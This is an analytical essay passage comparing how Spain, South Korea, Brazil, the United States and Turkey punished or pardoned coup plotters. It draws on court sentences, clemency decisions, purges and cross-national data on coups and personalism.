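The prosecution asked for twelve years for Fernández Hidalgo, while the other three faced up to fifteen. By most accounts, the court sentenced those three to about twelve years each. In 1980 a court-martial had given Tejero seven months for planning to capture the whole cabinet. The authorities stopped both plots before they began, so the longer sentences suggest that military judges had become much less willing to treat a conspiracy as idle talk. The judges may also have been responding to a bloodier and more detailed plan. The defendants still had some influence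 over the court. They objected to the presiding general, who had a reputation as a democrat, and another general replaced him.

### The alleged plot of 1985

Later press accounts describe another plot, to attack the Armed Forces Day parade in La Coruña in 1985. Officers and far-right civilians supposedly planned to blow up the stand where the king and the prime minister would be watching, and to blame the Basque separatists of ETA. Pérez López and Sánchez Tapia mention the case only in a footnote, where they say that the intelligence service CESID reportedly discovered the plan. They find it curious that nobody was arrested.

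No one was arrested or tried, so no court has tested the evidence. CESID may have broken up a real conspiracy quietly to protect its sources or avoid alarming the public. It may also have taken talk too seriously, or exaggerated it afterwards. The evidence is therefore too weak to count this as a fourth established conspiracy, after Galaxia, 23-F and the plot of October 1982, or to prove that the 1983 judgment failed to deter. If the plot was real, the government prevented an attack but gave up the chance to deter others with a public conviction. It also left the suspects free, some of them perhaps still serving in the military.

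### What changed in the army

Leopoldo Calvo-Sotelo became prime minister two days after 23-F. He limited punishment to those directly responsible and rejected a general purge, but he formed the first cabinet since the civil war with no military members. In May 1981 parliament passed a law in defence of the constitution, which strengthened the penalties for rebellion and let judges close media that supported rebellion. The law could not apply to 23-F because the coup attempt took place before it was passed.

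The intelligence reforms had a more direct effect. In March 1981 Oliart told parliament that the intelligence services had failed to detect 23-F, and he promised to reorganise them. Emilio Alonso Manglano took over CESID, and the interior minister, Juan José Rosón, set up a special police unit against coups. Its early results were poor. In June 1981 the unit helped to uncover an apparent plot and arrested six people, including Ynestrillas, but the authorities had to release them for lack of evidence. By the autumn of 1982 the services could follow suspects closely enough to arrest them with the plans in their possession.

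The government also scrapped an army emergency plan called Operation Diana. González feared that plotters could use such a plan as cover, because some 23-F proclamations had closely resembled it. Rosón told the committee that civilian authorities now asked the armed forces for help with specific tasks, as they had during the World Cup that summer.

The Socialists won the election and appointed Narcís Serra, a civilian and former mayor of Barcelona, as defence minister. A law of January 1984 gave the prime minister and the defence minister clear control of military policy and made the joint chiefs advisers rather than a collective command. It also created a chief of the defence staff, who worked under the minister. Serra reduced the size of the army and the number of regional commands. On 23-F, the regional commanders had been able to decide whether to support the coup.

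In 1987 another law reorganised the military courts. It abolished the Supreme Council of Military Justice and created a military chamber within the Supreme Court. It also ended the regional commanders' role as judicial authorities, which had made them responsible in 1982 for investigating their own officers. A new military penal code had already limited the military offence of rebellion to wartime, so the ordinary courts would try anyone who attempted a coup in peacetime.

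Spain joined NATO in May 1982, before the Socialists came to power, and voters confirmed its membership in a referendum in 1986. NATO gave ambitious officers an alternative to watching over domestic politics, but membership alone does not prevent coups. Greece and Turkey had both had coups while they were members. Muñoz and his colleagues made their plans only months after Spain joined, and still expected tacit support from the United States and Britain. Entry into the European Community in January 1986 gave Spain more to lose from a coup, since the Community accepted only democracies. The prospect of entry may have helped earlier, though it apparently did not deter the plotters of 1982.

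### Time served and pardons

In April 1983 the Supreme Court sentenced the three leaders to thirty years each, but none served much more than half of that. The release years below come from Ara. The times in custody are approximate and count from early 1981, when most of these men were arrested.

| | Final sentence | Released | Time in custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tejero | 30 years | 1996, parole | About 15 years |
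| Milans | 30 years | 1990 or 1991 | 9 to 10 years |
| Armada | 30 years | 1988, partial pardon | Nearly 8 years |
| Torres Rojas | 12 years | 1988 | About 7 years |
| Pardo Zancada | 12 years | 1987, parole | About 6 years |
| San Martín | 10 years | 1986, parole | About 5 years |
| Ibáñez Inglés | 10 years | Died in custody, 1987 | About 6 years |
| Manchado | 8 years | 1985, parole | About 4 years |
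| Gómez Iglesias | 6 years | 1984, pardon | About 3 years |

Ara says that Tejero spent thirteen years in prison, but it counts from 1983 and so leaves out the two years he had already spent in custody. It also says that Milans was released in 1991 after nine years and 121 days in prison, but counted from the day after the coup, that period would have ended in June 1990.

Armada and Gómez Iglesias, the CESID captain, received pardons after they declared that they accepted the constitution. Armada's poor health also counted in his favour. An insincere man can easily make such a declaration, but it is awkward for sympathisers who regard him as a hero. Tejero was refused a pardon in 1993, although the government let him move to an open prison regime. He served about twice as long as Armada, who had received the same sentence. This difference gave prisoners a reason to disown the coup, but Milans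 weakened that incentive by leaving prison on health grounds without renouncing it.

Even with early release, all three leaders spent longer in custody than Salan, who had served just over six years of a life sentence in France. By the time they left prison, Milans and Armada were too old to command troops and Tejero had long since lost his rank, so releasing them early carried little risk of another coup. The lighter punishments are harder to defend, because several captains who had taken part in the coup were suspended for only one to three years and could then return to duty, as Tejero had after Galaxia.

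### The officers who wanted democracy

The army treated the officers of the Unión Militar Democrática (UMD) far more harshly. They had founded this secret group in 1974, while Franco was still alive, to support free elections and civil rights. Muñoz Bolaños writes in *La última trinchera* that they never planned a coup, but wanted to keep the army from staging one against a future democracy. In July 1975 the army arrested nine of them. Milans del Bosch was one of the two generals who signed the arrest order.

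In March 1976 a court-martial convicted all nine of conspiracy to commit military rebellion. It sentenced them to between two and a half and eight years in prison, about 43 years in total, and expelled seven from the armed forces. An amnesty that July freed them but did not restore their careers.

General Gutiérrez Mellado had privately asked for clemency for the UMD officers. Two months after the amnesty, when he was about to begin reforming the army, he wrote that it could not take them back because their return would keep a wound open. Fernando Reinlein, one of the seven, later said Gutiérrez Mellado had to accept their exclusion to carry out his reforms. He may have been right to accept it in 1976, when most senior officers were still loyal to Franco's ideas and could have blocked the transition. The exclusion is much harder to justify after 1982, when a government with a large majority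 was replacing those senior officers. Parliament did not allow the UMD officers to return until December 1986. By then even the longest suspensions for 23-F had run out, so an officer who had joined the coup could return to duty sooner than one who had opposed the dictatorship.

### Why the plotting stopped

The failure of 23-F had already weakened the army's opposition to democracy. Pérez López and Sánchez Tapia agree with the political scientist Felipe Agüero that the army's resistance as an institution began to end there, and they regard the later plotters as isolated individuals. Generals almost stopped attacking government policy in public. The army's weaker opposition explains why Muñoz could not count on whole units, but not why he and his colleagues plotted anyway.

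The Supreme Court gave its judgment in April 1983, and no well-documented plot followed. This fits the view that the longer sentences deterred plotters, especially officers who had hoped to stay in the background as Armada had. But long sentences for the leaders had not been enough before. The first verdict gave Milans and Tejero thirty years in June 1982, and four months later two colonels were meeting Milans and preparing another coup. The Supreme Court's judgment also came less than six months after the Socialist victory, so it is unclear from the timing whether the judgment or the election mattered more.

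Intelligence work has a stronger claim, because it demonstrably stopped the plot of October 1982. It also strengthens deterrence. In the earlier calculation, an even chance of discovery in advance would halve the plotter's chance of success to 0.15 and lower the threshold for q from about 0.21 to about 0.09. That is a slightly larger effect than doubling the sentence. (This assumes that the state punishes a plotter it catches early as severely as one whose coup fails.)

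Generational change was too slow to explain much in the early 1980s, and the younger men were not reliably more democratic. All the signatories of the manifesto were captains or below, and the army became safer even as some of them rose to become generals, without attempting a coup. Whether or not their opinions changed, they could now have a career under a democratic government, and they had less and less reason to believe that other officers would follow them into a revolt.

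The election probably did much to change that belief. The Socialists won 202 of the 350 seats, and the army accepted a government that many of its officers had feared. A party that Tejero had founded in prison won fewer than 30,000 of some 21 million votes, which made it hard to claim that a silent majority was waiting for the army to act. The Socialists' majority also allowed them to pass their military reforms. The laws of 1984 and 1987 came too late to stop the known plots, but they made it harder for later officers to use the regional commands and military courts against the government.

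## Recent cases: South Korea, Brazil and the United States

The plotters in Berlin, Algiers and Madrid were mostly soldiers attacking a government they did not lead, but in three recent cases the central figure was an elected president. An illegal attempt by a sitting leader to take or keep power is called a self-coup. Courts in South Korea and Brazil have convicted former presidents over such attempts. American prosecutors charged Donald Trump with conspiring to overturn an election he had lost, before voters returned him to office.

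It is too early to judge the long-term effects of any of these responses. In early December 2026 the main South Korean verdict was under appeal, Brazil's Supreme Court was still voting on a law that could shorten the plotters' sentences, and less than two years had passed since the American clemency.

### Six hours of martial law in South Korea

Late on 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol, a conservative whose opponents controlled the National Assembly, declared martial law on television. He sent troops to the Assembly and to the election commission. According to an indictment cited in CNA's *South Korea ex-commanders jailed up to 18 years over martial law*, Yoon told one general that soldiers could shoot if they had to. He urged another to get inside quickly, before enough members had arrived to vote. Members got past the soldiers and police and rejected martial law by 190 votes to none,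 according to the Washington Examiner's *Former South Korean President Yoon sentenced to life in prison*. Martial law lasted about six hours.

The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, eleven days after he declared martial law. This suspended his powers, including his command of the army. The Constitutional Court removed him from office on 4 April 2025, and his rival Lee Jae Myung won the early election that followed. The criminal verdict came more than fourteen months after the declaration. That delay could have been dangerous if Yoon had kept his powers, since even after his impeachment he used the presidential guards to resist arrest.

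The courts also found that in October 2024 Yoon had ordered drones to fly towards the North Korean capital, hoping to provoke a reaction that would justify martial law. The Spanish plotters of 1982 had likewise considered provoking a terrorist attack. On 4 December 2026 an appeals court reduced Yoon's sentence for the drone flights from 30 years to 23, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea court reduces Yoon’s jail sentence in North Korea drone case*. Yoon says the flights were a legitimate response to North Korean provocations, and his lawyers plan to appeal again.

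### The president and his commanders in court

On 19 February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court convicted Yoon of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison. Prosecutors had asked for the death penalty, the only other sentence the law allowed (Xinhua, *S. Korea's special counsel seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon*, 2026). South Korea has executed nobody since 1997, so the two sentences differ less in practice than they seem to. RTHK (2026) reported that most analysts had expected a life sentence because the attempt was badly planned and nobody died.

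Yoon maintains that he only wanted to warn the opposition. Prosecutors sought the death penalty again on appeal, calling his life sentence too lenient (The Korea Times, *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law*, 2026). The appeals court plans to rule on 26 January 2027. Another of his sentences is already final. On 9 July, the Supreme Court upheld seven years in prison for bypassing cabinet members, falsifying the martial law proclamation and resisting arrest (Kim, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026).

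The defence minister stood trial with Yoon, and five commanders received their sentences on 21 September. China Daily (2026) reports the minister's sentence, and The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026) reports the commanders' sentences. All are first-instance sentences.

| Defendant | Prosecutors sought | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Yong-hyun, defence minister | Life | 30 years |
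| Yeo In-hyung, counterintelligence | 30 years | 18 years |
| Lee Jin-woo, capital defence | 30 years | 15 years |
| Moon Sang-ho, military intelligence | 20 years | 12 years |
| Park An-su, army chief of staff | 25 years | 10 years |
| Kwak Jong-keun, special forces | 20 years | 9 years |

Kwak received the shortest sentence of the five, although the judges found that he had played the leading part in sending special forces to the Assembly. He had made a written statement early in the investigation and testified consistently against Yoon, and the law that set up the special prosecution required a reduction for such help (최, 2026, *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형...1심 "여인형 18년·이진우 15년*). Such leniency may even strengthen deterrence, because a plotter who knows that his colleagues can shorten their own sentences by testifying has to expect a higher chance of punishment.

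The judges gave some credit for restraint. Park had forbidden the special forces to use Tasers and blank ammunition. Lee had told his men to go unarmed, and they used no direct force. But the court did not excuse Lee, because it attributed the lack of direct force largely to citizens' resistance and to officers and soldiers at the scene who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

Officers further down the chain of command received long sentences for obeying orders. Colonel Kim Hyun-tae, who led a special forces unit under Kwak, was sentenced to twelve years, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-special forces commander sentenced to 12-year prison term for martial law role* (2026). Prosecutors accused him of leading the troops who broke the Assembly's windows and cut its power. His sentence was three years longer than that of Kwak, the general who had sent him, a difference that is hard to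 explain without Kwak's cooperation.

Stalling was much safer. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who served under Lee, testified that he had told reinforcements not to cross a bridge on the way to the Assembly, and the defence ministry later decorated him and several others. If reports of punitive postings are right, France treated its loyal conscripts much worse in 1961. An officer in Seoul who receives a doubtful order can now compare Cho's medal with Kim's twelve-year sentence. That comparison is especially useful in a self-coup, where the order comes from the lawful commander-in-chief. The lieutenants at Campamento could at least have known that Tejero had no authority over parliament.

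### The prime minister's appeal

The case of Han Duck-soo, Yoon's prime minister, shows how hard it is to judge civilians who went along. Han had proposed calling a cabinet meeting before Yoon declared martial law. Prosecutors said he wanted to make the declaration look legal, while Han said he had tried to talk Yoon out of it. The trial court sentenced him to 23 years, partly because it thought he had a duty to stop the president. The appeals court rejected part of that reasoning and reduced the sentence to 15 years.

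On 19 November 2026 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction by nine votes to three and sent the case back. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Top court partially reverses ruling in former prime minister's martial law case*, the majority held that calling the meeting did not prove an intention to help Yoon, who went ahead as soon as he had a quorum. It added that judges must not bend the principles of criminal law because a crime is serious. The court did not overturn the findings that Han had discussed cutting off power and water to critical media and had helped to falsify documents. Han remains in custody.

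KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister* reports that the ruling Democratic Party accused the chief justice of a "judicial insurrection" and that some of its leaders threatened to impeach him. The threat is less drastic so far than de Gaulle's abolition of a tribunal after a verdict he disliked. But the Korean court, in the judgment that prompted the threat, had called martial law unconstitutional and objected only to the proof against one man.

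### Chun Doo-hwan and the habit of pardoning presidents

South Korea had convicted a president of insurrection before. General Chun Doo-hwan took control of the army in December 1979, extended martial law in May 1980 and had troops crush an uprising in the city of Gwangju, killing at least about 200 people. He ruled until 1988. In 1995 prosecutors at first declined to charge him, reasoning that the law could not punish a successful coup. After protests, parliament passed a special law to get around the time limit for prosecution. A court sentenced Chun to death in August 1996, and an appeals court reduced the sentence to life in prison.

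In April 1997 South Korea's Supreme Court upheld the life sentence and rejected the idea that success makes a coup lawful. The Leipzig judges of 1921 had accepted that a successful revolution creates new law, because their own republic came from one. Under the Korean ruling, plotters who succeed can still be punished, but only after they lose power.

Chun left prison in December 1997, about two years after his arrest. President Kim Young-sam pardoned him with the agreement of the president-elect, Kim Dae-jung, whom Chun's regime had sentenced to death. The main candidates in that month's election had spoken in favour of clemency, partly to win votes in Chun's home region. There was a reasonable case for the pardon, since Chun was 66, his network in the army was gone, and a former victim was offering reconciliation. No soldier has attempted a coup in South Korea since.

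But later presidents convicted of crimes also received pardons. Park Geun-hye, convicted of corruption, was pardoned in 2021, and in 2022 Yoon himself pardoned Lee Myung-bak, whom prosecutors under Yoon had investigated. Yoon therefore had good reason to believe that a South Korean president who goes to prison comes out early. Nobody knows whether he thought about this in December 2024, but if he did, he would have seen a life sentence as much less severe than its name suggests.

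Yoon's prospects of a pardon are poor for now, because President Lee, who holds the pardon power until 2030, was on the list of politicians the soldiers were supposed to arrest.

### Brazil convicts its generals

Brazil's army had even more reason to expect forgiveness. In 1956 President Juscelino Kubitschek amnestied air force officers who had rebelled against him, and their leader, Haroldo Veloso, took part in a second revolt in 1959. Soldiers overthrew the elected government in 1964 and ruled for 21 years. In 1979 the regime passed an amnesty that freed many of its opponents but also protected officials who had tortured them. The Supreme Court upheld the amnesty in 2010, and no court punished the generals who led the 1964 coup.

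President Jair Bolsonaro, a former army captain, lost the October 2022 election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. Prosecutors said he then tried to get the armed forces to keep him in office. The heads of the army and air force refused and later testified against him, while the navy's commander, Admiral Almir Garnier, offered support. On 8 January 2023, a week after Lula took office, Bolsonaro's supporters stormed the Congress, the presidential palace and the Supreme Court.

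On 11 September 2025 a panel of the Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro of leading the plot and sentenced him to 27 years and three months (The Rio Times, *Brazil Lawmaker Sees Deal in Bolsonaro Law*, 2026). It sentenced General Walter Braga Netto, Bolsonaro's running mate, to 26 years. Garnier received 24 years, General Augusto Heleno 21 and General Paulo Sérgio Nogueira, a former defence minister, 19. Bolsonaro has been under house arrest on health grounds since March 2026.

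The court convicted by four votes to one. The dissenting judge, Luiz Fux, argued that the Supreme Court had no jurisdiction over defendants who had left office. Trying the case there also meant that no higher court could review the verdict. Justice Alexandre de Moraes, who led the case, was one of the people the plotters had allegedly planned to kill. Brazil therefore exposed itself to an objection similar to the one raised against special courts, although it did not create one. Spain avoided that objection in 1983, when judges who had not sat in the trial heard the appeal.

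### The fight over the sentences

Congress answered with Law 15,402, known as the Dosimetria (sentence calculation) law. It passed the bill in December 2025, Lula vetoed it, and on 30 April 2026 Congress overrode him by 318 votes to 144 in the lower house and 49 to 24 in the Senate. According to The Rio Times' *Brazil Court Tests Law Cutting Coup Terms* (2026), the law makes three main changes:

- Judges may no longer add up penalties for attempting a coup and for attempting to abolish democratic rule in the same context. They take the heavier one and raise it by between one sixth and one half.
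- People who acted in a crowd get a reduction of one to two thirds, unless they financed the acts or led them.
- Prisoners can move to a less strict regime after serving one sixth of the sentence, with higher thresholds for some offenders.

If a court imposes eight years for the coup and six for the attack on democratic rule, the total under the old method is fourteen years. Under the new method, the total ranges from nine years and four months to twelve years, and the convict might leave the strictest prison regime after two years or less.

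The reduction for crowds separates followers from leaders, as the German amnesty of 1920 tried to do. Brazilian judges have already decided who led, so the distinction is less open to abuse. Supporters of the law pointed to an elderly woman sentenced to fifteen years. But the other two changes can also help leaders. Neves (2026), in *Decisão do STF pode reduzir prisão de Bolsonaro*, reports an estimate that Bolsonaro could move to a milder prison regime after about two years and four months. A sixth of his present sentence would be about four and a half years, so the estimate must also assume a shorter total or credit for work and study. Opponents object that the law treats people who attacked democracy better than other violent offenders.

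Moraes suspended the law's use in the 8 January cases the day after it took effect. *Moraes vota pela validade da Lei da Dosimetria* (Anjos, 2026) summarises the vote he cast on the law's validity on 4 December. He voted to uphold the law but let judges keep adding up penalties when the crimes consisted of separate acts. He noted that the court had found separate acts in Bolsonaro's case. This could leave Bolsonaro's sentence unchanged. Moraes also declared even partial amnesties or pardons for crimes against democracy unconstitutional. The other justices have until 15 December to vote. If they agree with him, the next majority will be unable to grant clemency to coup plotters, a restriction found in none of the older cases.

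Striking down the law would protect the sentences, but the court would somewhat damage its own standing, because the same judge would have led the trial, suspended the law and shaped the ruling on it. The Senate's lawyers argue that the court may not strike down a criminal law merely because it disagrees with Congress. A leader of Lula's party claims that the court and Congress have made a deal to help Bolsonaro, but no document supports this claim.

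### The American prosecutions and the clemency of 2025

On 6 January 2021 supporters of President Trump broke into the Capitol in Washington while Congress was certifying Joe Biden's election victory, delaying the count for several hours. Federal prosecutors charged nearly 1,600 people in ordinary courts over the next four years, and about 1,270 had been convicted by January 2025. Two thirds of those sentenced by then received jail or prison terms. The longest sentence, 22 years, went to Enrique Tarrio, leader of the far-right Proud Boys. Stewart Rhodes, who led the Oath Keepers, an armed anti-government group, received 18 years. Juries had convicted both men of seditious conspiracy.

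Trump himself was never criminally tried for the attack. The House impeached him within a week, but the Senate acquitted him. Prosecutors did not indict him until August 2023, thirty-one months after the attack, whereas South Korea indicted Yoon less than two months after he declared martial law. In July 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that presidents have broad immunity for official acts. Trump won the election that November, and prosecutors dropped the case because the Justice Department does not prosecute a sitting president. A trial in 2022 might still have ended in acquittal, but it would not have overlapped with a presidential campaign.

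On 20 January 2025, hours after taking office, Trump commuted the sentences of fourteen people, including Rhodes, and pardoned everyone else convicted over the attack. He also ordered prosecutors to drop the remaining cases. Tarrio had served less than three years. Pompilio (2026) notes in *The Jan. 6 Pardons* that nobody reviewed individual cases, considered the risk of new crimes or notified victims. The Justice Department normally requires a five-year wait and a background investigation. De Gaulle, by contrast, had released the OAS prisoners in stages.

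In May 2026 the administration announced a $1.776 billion fund for people it considered victims of politically motivated prosecution. The acting attorney general would not rule out payments to rioters who had assaulted police officers. After Republicans and others objected, the Justice Department began to retreat from the plan.

### The dispute over the word "coup"

Americans disagree about whether 6 January was a coup attempt. The House committee that investigated it called it the culmination of an attempted coup. The Cline Center at the University of Illinois, which keeps a dataset of coups, also classified it as an attempted coup. Trump's supporters describe the day as a protest that got out of hand. PBS's *Trump administration's reframing of Jan. 6 reignites accountability debate* shows Trump calling the imprisoned rioters "hostages" as he signed the pardons.

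Some critics of Trump also avoid the word "coup". No military unit took part, most of the rioters held no office, and occupying the Capitol would not have given them control of the government. These are good reasons not to call the riot on its own a coup. The case for "self-coup" rests more on what Trump and his advisers did in the weeks before. They pressed state officials to change results, organised false slates of electors, and urged Vice President Mike Pence to reject genuine ones. If Pence had agreed, Trump might have stayed in office despite losing the election. Trump says he sincerely believed he had won and was using lawful means, and no criminal court has ruled on that defence.

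### What the pardoned people did next

Pompilio, writing for the legal publication Lawfare, found that at least 97 of the people who received clemency, or about one in sixteen, had been arrested for, charged with or convicted of other crimes since the riot. Earlier counts had found between 33 and 39. The new cases include 41 people accused or convicted of violent crimes and 28 involving guns.

The figure covers everything since January 2021, so it does not measure the effect of the pardons. Only five cases involve conduct during a period when, without the pardons, the person would have been locked up. Three of those five people have been convicted, one of them for child molestation, while one case is pending and one ended without charges. Some of the gun cases came from searches prompted by the riot investigation. The study also has no comparison group. Six per cent over five years is far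 below the usual rearrest rate for people leaving American prisons, though many of these defendants had never been in prison. However, Pompilio probably missed cases in local courts.

Most of these crimes are weak evidence of whether the clemency encourages political violence. One recent case is more relevant. NDTV's *Man Pardoned By Trump Over January 6 Role Charged With Threatening Judges* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged Cleveland Meredith, who had received 28 months for threats in 2021, over a post saying that the judges in the riot cases would be executed. He has not been convicted of this. No presidential transfer of power has taken place since the pardons, so nobody has had another opportunity to disrupt one.

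### When the defendant has voters

Tejero's party won fewer than 30,000 votes, and the lawyer who campaigned for the French generals won about five per cent. Bolsonaro received 58 million votes in 2022, just over 49 per cent, and Trump about 77 million in 2024. Followers of a convicted party leader can vote for a programme that includes his release, whereas a convicted officer has to wait for politicians to decide that mercy is safe or useful.

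Some defendants expected Trump's return to office to protect them. MacFarlane (2026), in *This Pardoned Jan 6 Riot Defendant Might Remain Behind Bars for Life*, describes a 2024 hearing at which John Banuelos, accused of firing a gun during the riot, told the judge he had nothing to worry about because Trump would be in office in six months. Trump did pardon him, but Banuelos is now in jail in Utah on other charges.

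Such a hope can substantially change the earlier deterrence condition. Suppose the punishment of 20 means 20 years in prison, and there is an even chance that the plotter's allies win the next election and free him after four. His expected time in prison is then 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 4 = 12 years, and the threshold for q rises from about 0.21 to 0.36. Doubling the sentence to 40 years would raise his expected time only to 22 years, because he would serve the extra years only if his allies lost.

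Clemency of this kind also has a democratic argument that the Kapp amnesty lacked, because Trump promised the pardons during his campaign and voters elected him knowing this. But they chose between two candidates on many issues, so the result does not show that most of them wanted to free people who had beaten policemen. Letting an election decide whether to punish an attempt to overturn an election is also somewhat circular, since the person who benefits may be the man who refused to accept the last result.

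Barring a leader with a mass following from office is the nearest equivalent to disbanding a rebel officer's regiment. Brazil's electoral court had already barred Bolsonaro in June 2023, for eight years from the 2022 election, over his attacks on the voting system. A ban is milder than prison and much quicker to impose, but it takes a choice away from voters and does not stop an ally from running on a promise of clemency. In the United States, the Senate could have barred Trump by a simple majority if it had first convicted him in February 2021. Fifty-seven senators voted to convict, ten fewer than the constitution required.

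## How the cases compare and what larger datasets show

Germany, France and Spain differed most in how long they imprisoned the coup leaders and in what they did about the units and contacts that had supported them.

| | Germany, 1920 | France, 1961 | Spain, 1981 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Ordinary supreme court | Special courts | Military court, then civilian Supreme Court |
| Participants punished | 1 of 705 criminal cases | No reliable total; the best-known leaders all convicted | 30 of 33 defendants; most of some 200 guards never tried |
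| Longest time served by a leader | Under four years, perhaps none (Jagow) | 6 years 2 months (Salan) | About 15 years (Tejero) |
| Purge | Fewer than one in five of the 775 officers reviewed | Several rebel units disbanded, officers arrested or removed | No general purge; officers with long sentences removed |
| Plotters' network | Survived as Organisation Consul | Fugitives led the OAS until the arrests of 1962–63 | Partly survived until the arrests of October 1982 |
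| Grievance | Survived | Lost its object in July 1962 | Faded slowly |
| Later attempts | Munich putsch of 1923; assassinations | No coup; OAS terrorism and attacks on de Gaulle | Plot of October 1982, stopped in advance |
| Regime | Ended in 1933 | Survives | Survives |

All three countries let most of the followers go, so leniency towards ordinary soldiers cannot explain why Germany fared worse. But leniency was not always safe. The Spanish army ignored Pardo Zancada's dealings with the 1978 plotters, and he joined the next coup.

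Later trouble depended more on whether the plotters kept their commands and contacts than on how long they spent in prison. Ehrhardt's officers regrouped. In France, the government broke up the units that had marched, and no regiment rebelled again. Spain imprisoned its coup leaders longest but purged few officers, and it faced another plot within twenty months. This pattern also has exceptions, since purging the rebels would not have reached Bastien-Thiry, and Hitler built his party outside Ehrhardt's brigade.

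Early release did little harm once the plotters' cause was lost. The French generals and the Spanish leaders returned to private life and remained there. Hitler left prison in 1924 and Tejero in 1980, when many people still shared their grievances. Both went back to working against the constitution, although Hitler never tried another armed coup.

### Why most failed coups are a poor comparison

About half of all coup attempts since 1946 have failed, so there are many cases beyond these three. But nearly three quarters of all attempts took place in dictatorships. LSE's *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, a project by master's students, puts the share of coups under non-democratic governments at over 90 per cent. The figures probably differ because the students count countries that hold rigged elections as non-democratic.

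A response that protects a dictator may do nothing for democracy, or may destroy what little of it exists, but a researcher who counts only later coups would still call it a success if none followed. In Sierra Leone, Siaka Stevens had won an election in 1967 and was moving towards one-party rule when soldiers attacked his residence in March 1971. He brought in at least 200 troops from neighbouring Guinea, purged officers from the Temne ethnic group and had parliament make him executive president. He also set up a paramilitary force that helped his party win 84 of the 85 contested seats in the 1973 election. The cycle of coups that had begun in 1967 ended, and Stevens stayed in power until he retired in 1985.

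### Purges and personal power

Easton and Siverson (2018), in *Leader survival and purges after a failed coup d’état*, come closest to testing the effect of harsh punishment directly. They built a dataset grading how severely leaders punished people after surviving a coup, then measured how long those leaders stayed in office. Authoritarian leaders who carried out harsher purges tended to stay in office longer, but democratic leaders who did so did not. Changes in military spending did not lengthen tenure for either group.

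Punishing plotters may still help democracies, because time in office, a reasonable measure of a dictator's success, is a poor measure of an elected leader's. Chancellor Bauer resigned less than two weeks after Kapp gave up. Adolfo Suárez, Spain's prime minister, had already resigned before the coup attempt of 23 February 1981 and left office two days after it. De Gaulle stayed for another eight years. By this measure Spain did worst of the three, although its democracy survived and its army came under civilian control.

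The result for dictators is also open to doubt, because a ruler who can arrest half his officer corps is probably in a strong position already. This may be especially true after a coup. Koga's dissertation, *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, covers military purges under 438 dictators in 110 countries between 1969 and 2003. It argues that any coup, even a failed one, temporarily makes it harder for the people around a dictator to coordinate against him, and that dictators use this time to purge.

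Purges are only one way of gathering power. The political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz devised a score for personalism, the degree to which one ruler controls a dictatorship at the expense of the allies who helped put him in power. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines eight indicators. Four concern the security forces, including whether the ruler has his own paramilitary guard and whether he promotes officers for loyalty. The other four concern the ruling party and high offices.

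In data on 114 countries between 1946 and 2010, which include 139 failed coups, a dictator's score rises by an average of 0.009 in a year without a coup attempt and 0.06 in a year when he survives one. A regression that compares each ruler with himself, to remove fixed differences between rulers, predicts a rise from 0.37 to 0.50 within two years of a failed coup. The increase is concentrated in the security forces, and it remains when purges are left out of the score.

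A stricter test compares 23 periods of rule that included a failed coup with a synthetic control, a weighted mixture drawn from 39 periods that included only a successful one. The mixture was chosen to match the first group before the failed coup. The two groups' scores followed similar paths until then, but a year later they were 0.06 apart. This is good evidence of a short-term effect, though rulers whom a coup eventually removed may have been weaker all along. Over longer periods the estimated effect is smaller and statistically much less certain.

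Failed assassinations and new civil wars do not produce the same jump, probably because a coup forces people inside the regime to take sides. The ruler learns whom to remove, and those who stayed loyal have reason to fear that a rival faction would remove them. After a failed coup, a democratic government also learns which commanders were disloyal and can dismiss them, so the danger is what else it does while its opponents are weak.

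Clayton Thyne and Jonathan Powell were more optimistic. They found that failed coups could also lead autocracies towards democracy, because a frightened ruler may share power to remove the causes of discontent. When Powell and two colleagues later re-examined African cases, they suspected some of the apparent successes were false positives. They suggested that a failed coup tends to push a country further in the direction it was already going. Mass protest may also matter, since its association with democratic change almost doubles when there is also a coup. Without such protest, failed coups show no systematic effect on whether a country becomes more autocratic. This may still be consistent with the personalism findings, because a dictator can take power from his own allies without changing his country's democracy score.

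Rulers may also fear looking weak. *Tenure through Tyranny?* uses monthly data on leaders in 69 African and Latin American states from 1990 to 2006 and finds that they were vulnerable to coups when they repressed dissent less than observers would normally have expected. The finding concerns protests and other challenges by dissidents, so we can infer little from it about sentences for soldiers, but it suggests why a government that has just survived a coup may crack down on people who had nothing to do with it.

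### Turkey after 2016

On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's elected government. Soldiers fired on crowds, aircraft bombed parliament, and about 250 people died, not counting the plotters. The government blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a cleric living in the United States who had once been Erdoğan's ally. Gülen denied ordering the coup. Many outside analysts accept that some of his followers took part, but disagree about how much his movement directed it.

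The government had a strong case for acting quickly and widely. Gülen's followers had spent decades entering the police, the courts and the army, often without revealing their loyalties, so arresting only the officers who took part in the coup could have left much of a hostile network in place. Courts later convicted nearly 5,000 people over the coup itself and sentenced about 3,000 of them to life. Some were air force cadets who said their officers had told them they were going on an exercise.

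The purge reached far beyond the coup's participants. Authorities suspended more than 2,700 judges and prosecutors within a day, which suggests that officials had drawn up lists beforehand. During the two-year state of emergency, the government dismissed more than 125,000 public employees by decree, including tens of thousands of teachers, and closed well over a hundred media outlets. It usually named the dismissed employees in an annex without giving individual reasons. A commission reviewed about 127,000 applications and ruled for the applicant in roughly one case in seven. Either the original lists were far more accurate than the speed of the purge suggests, or the review was not very independent.

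Turkish courts also convicted people of belonging to a terrorist organisation largely because they had used ByLock, an encrypted messaging app popular with Gülen's followers. In September 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher convicted in this way. It held that the Turkish courts had treated use of the app as almost automatic proof of the crime, without properly establishing what he knew or intended. The European court had about 8,500 similar complaints pending.

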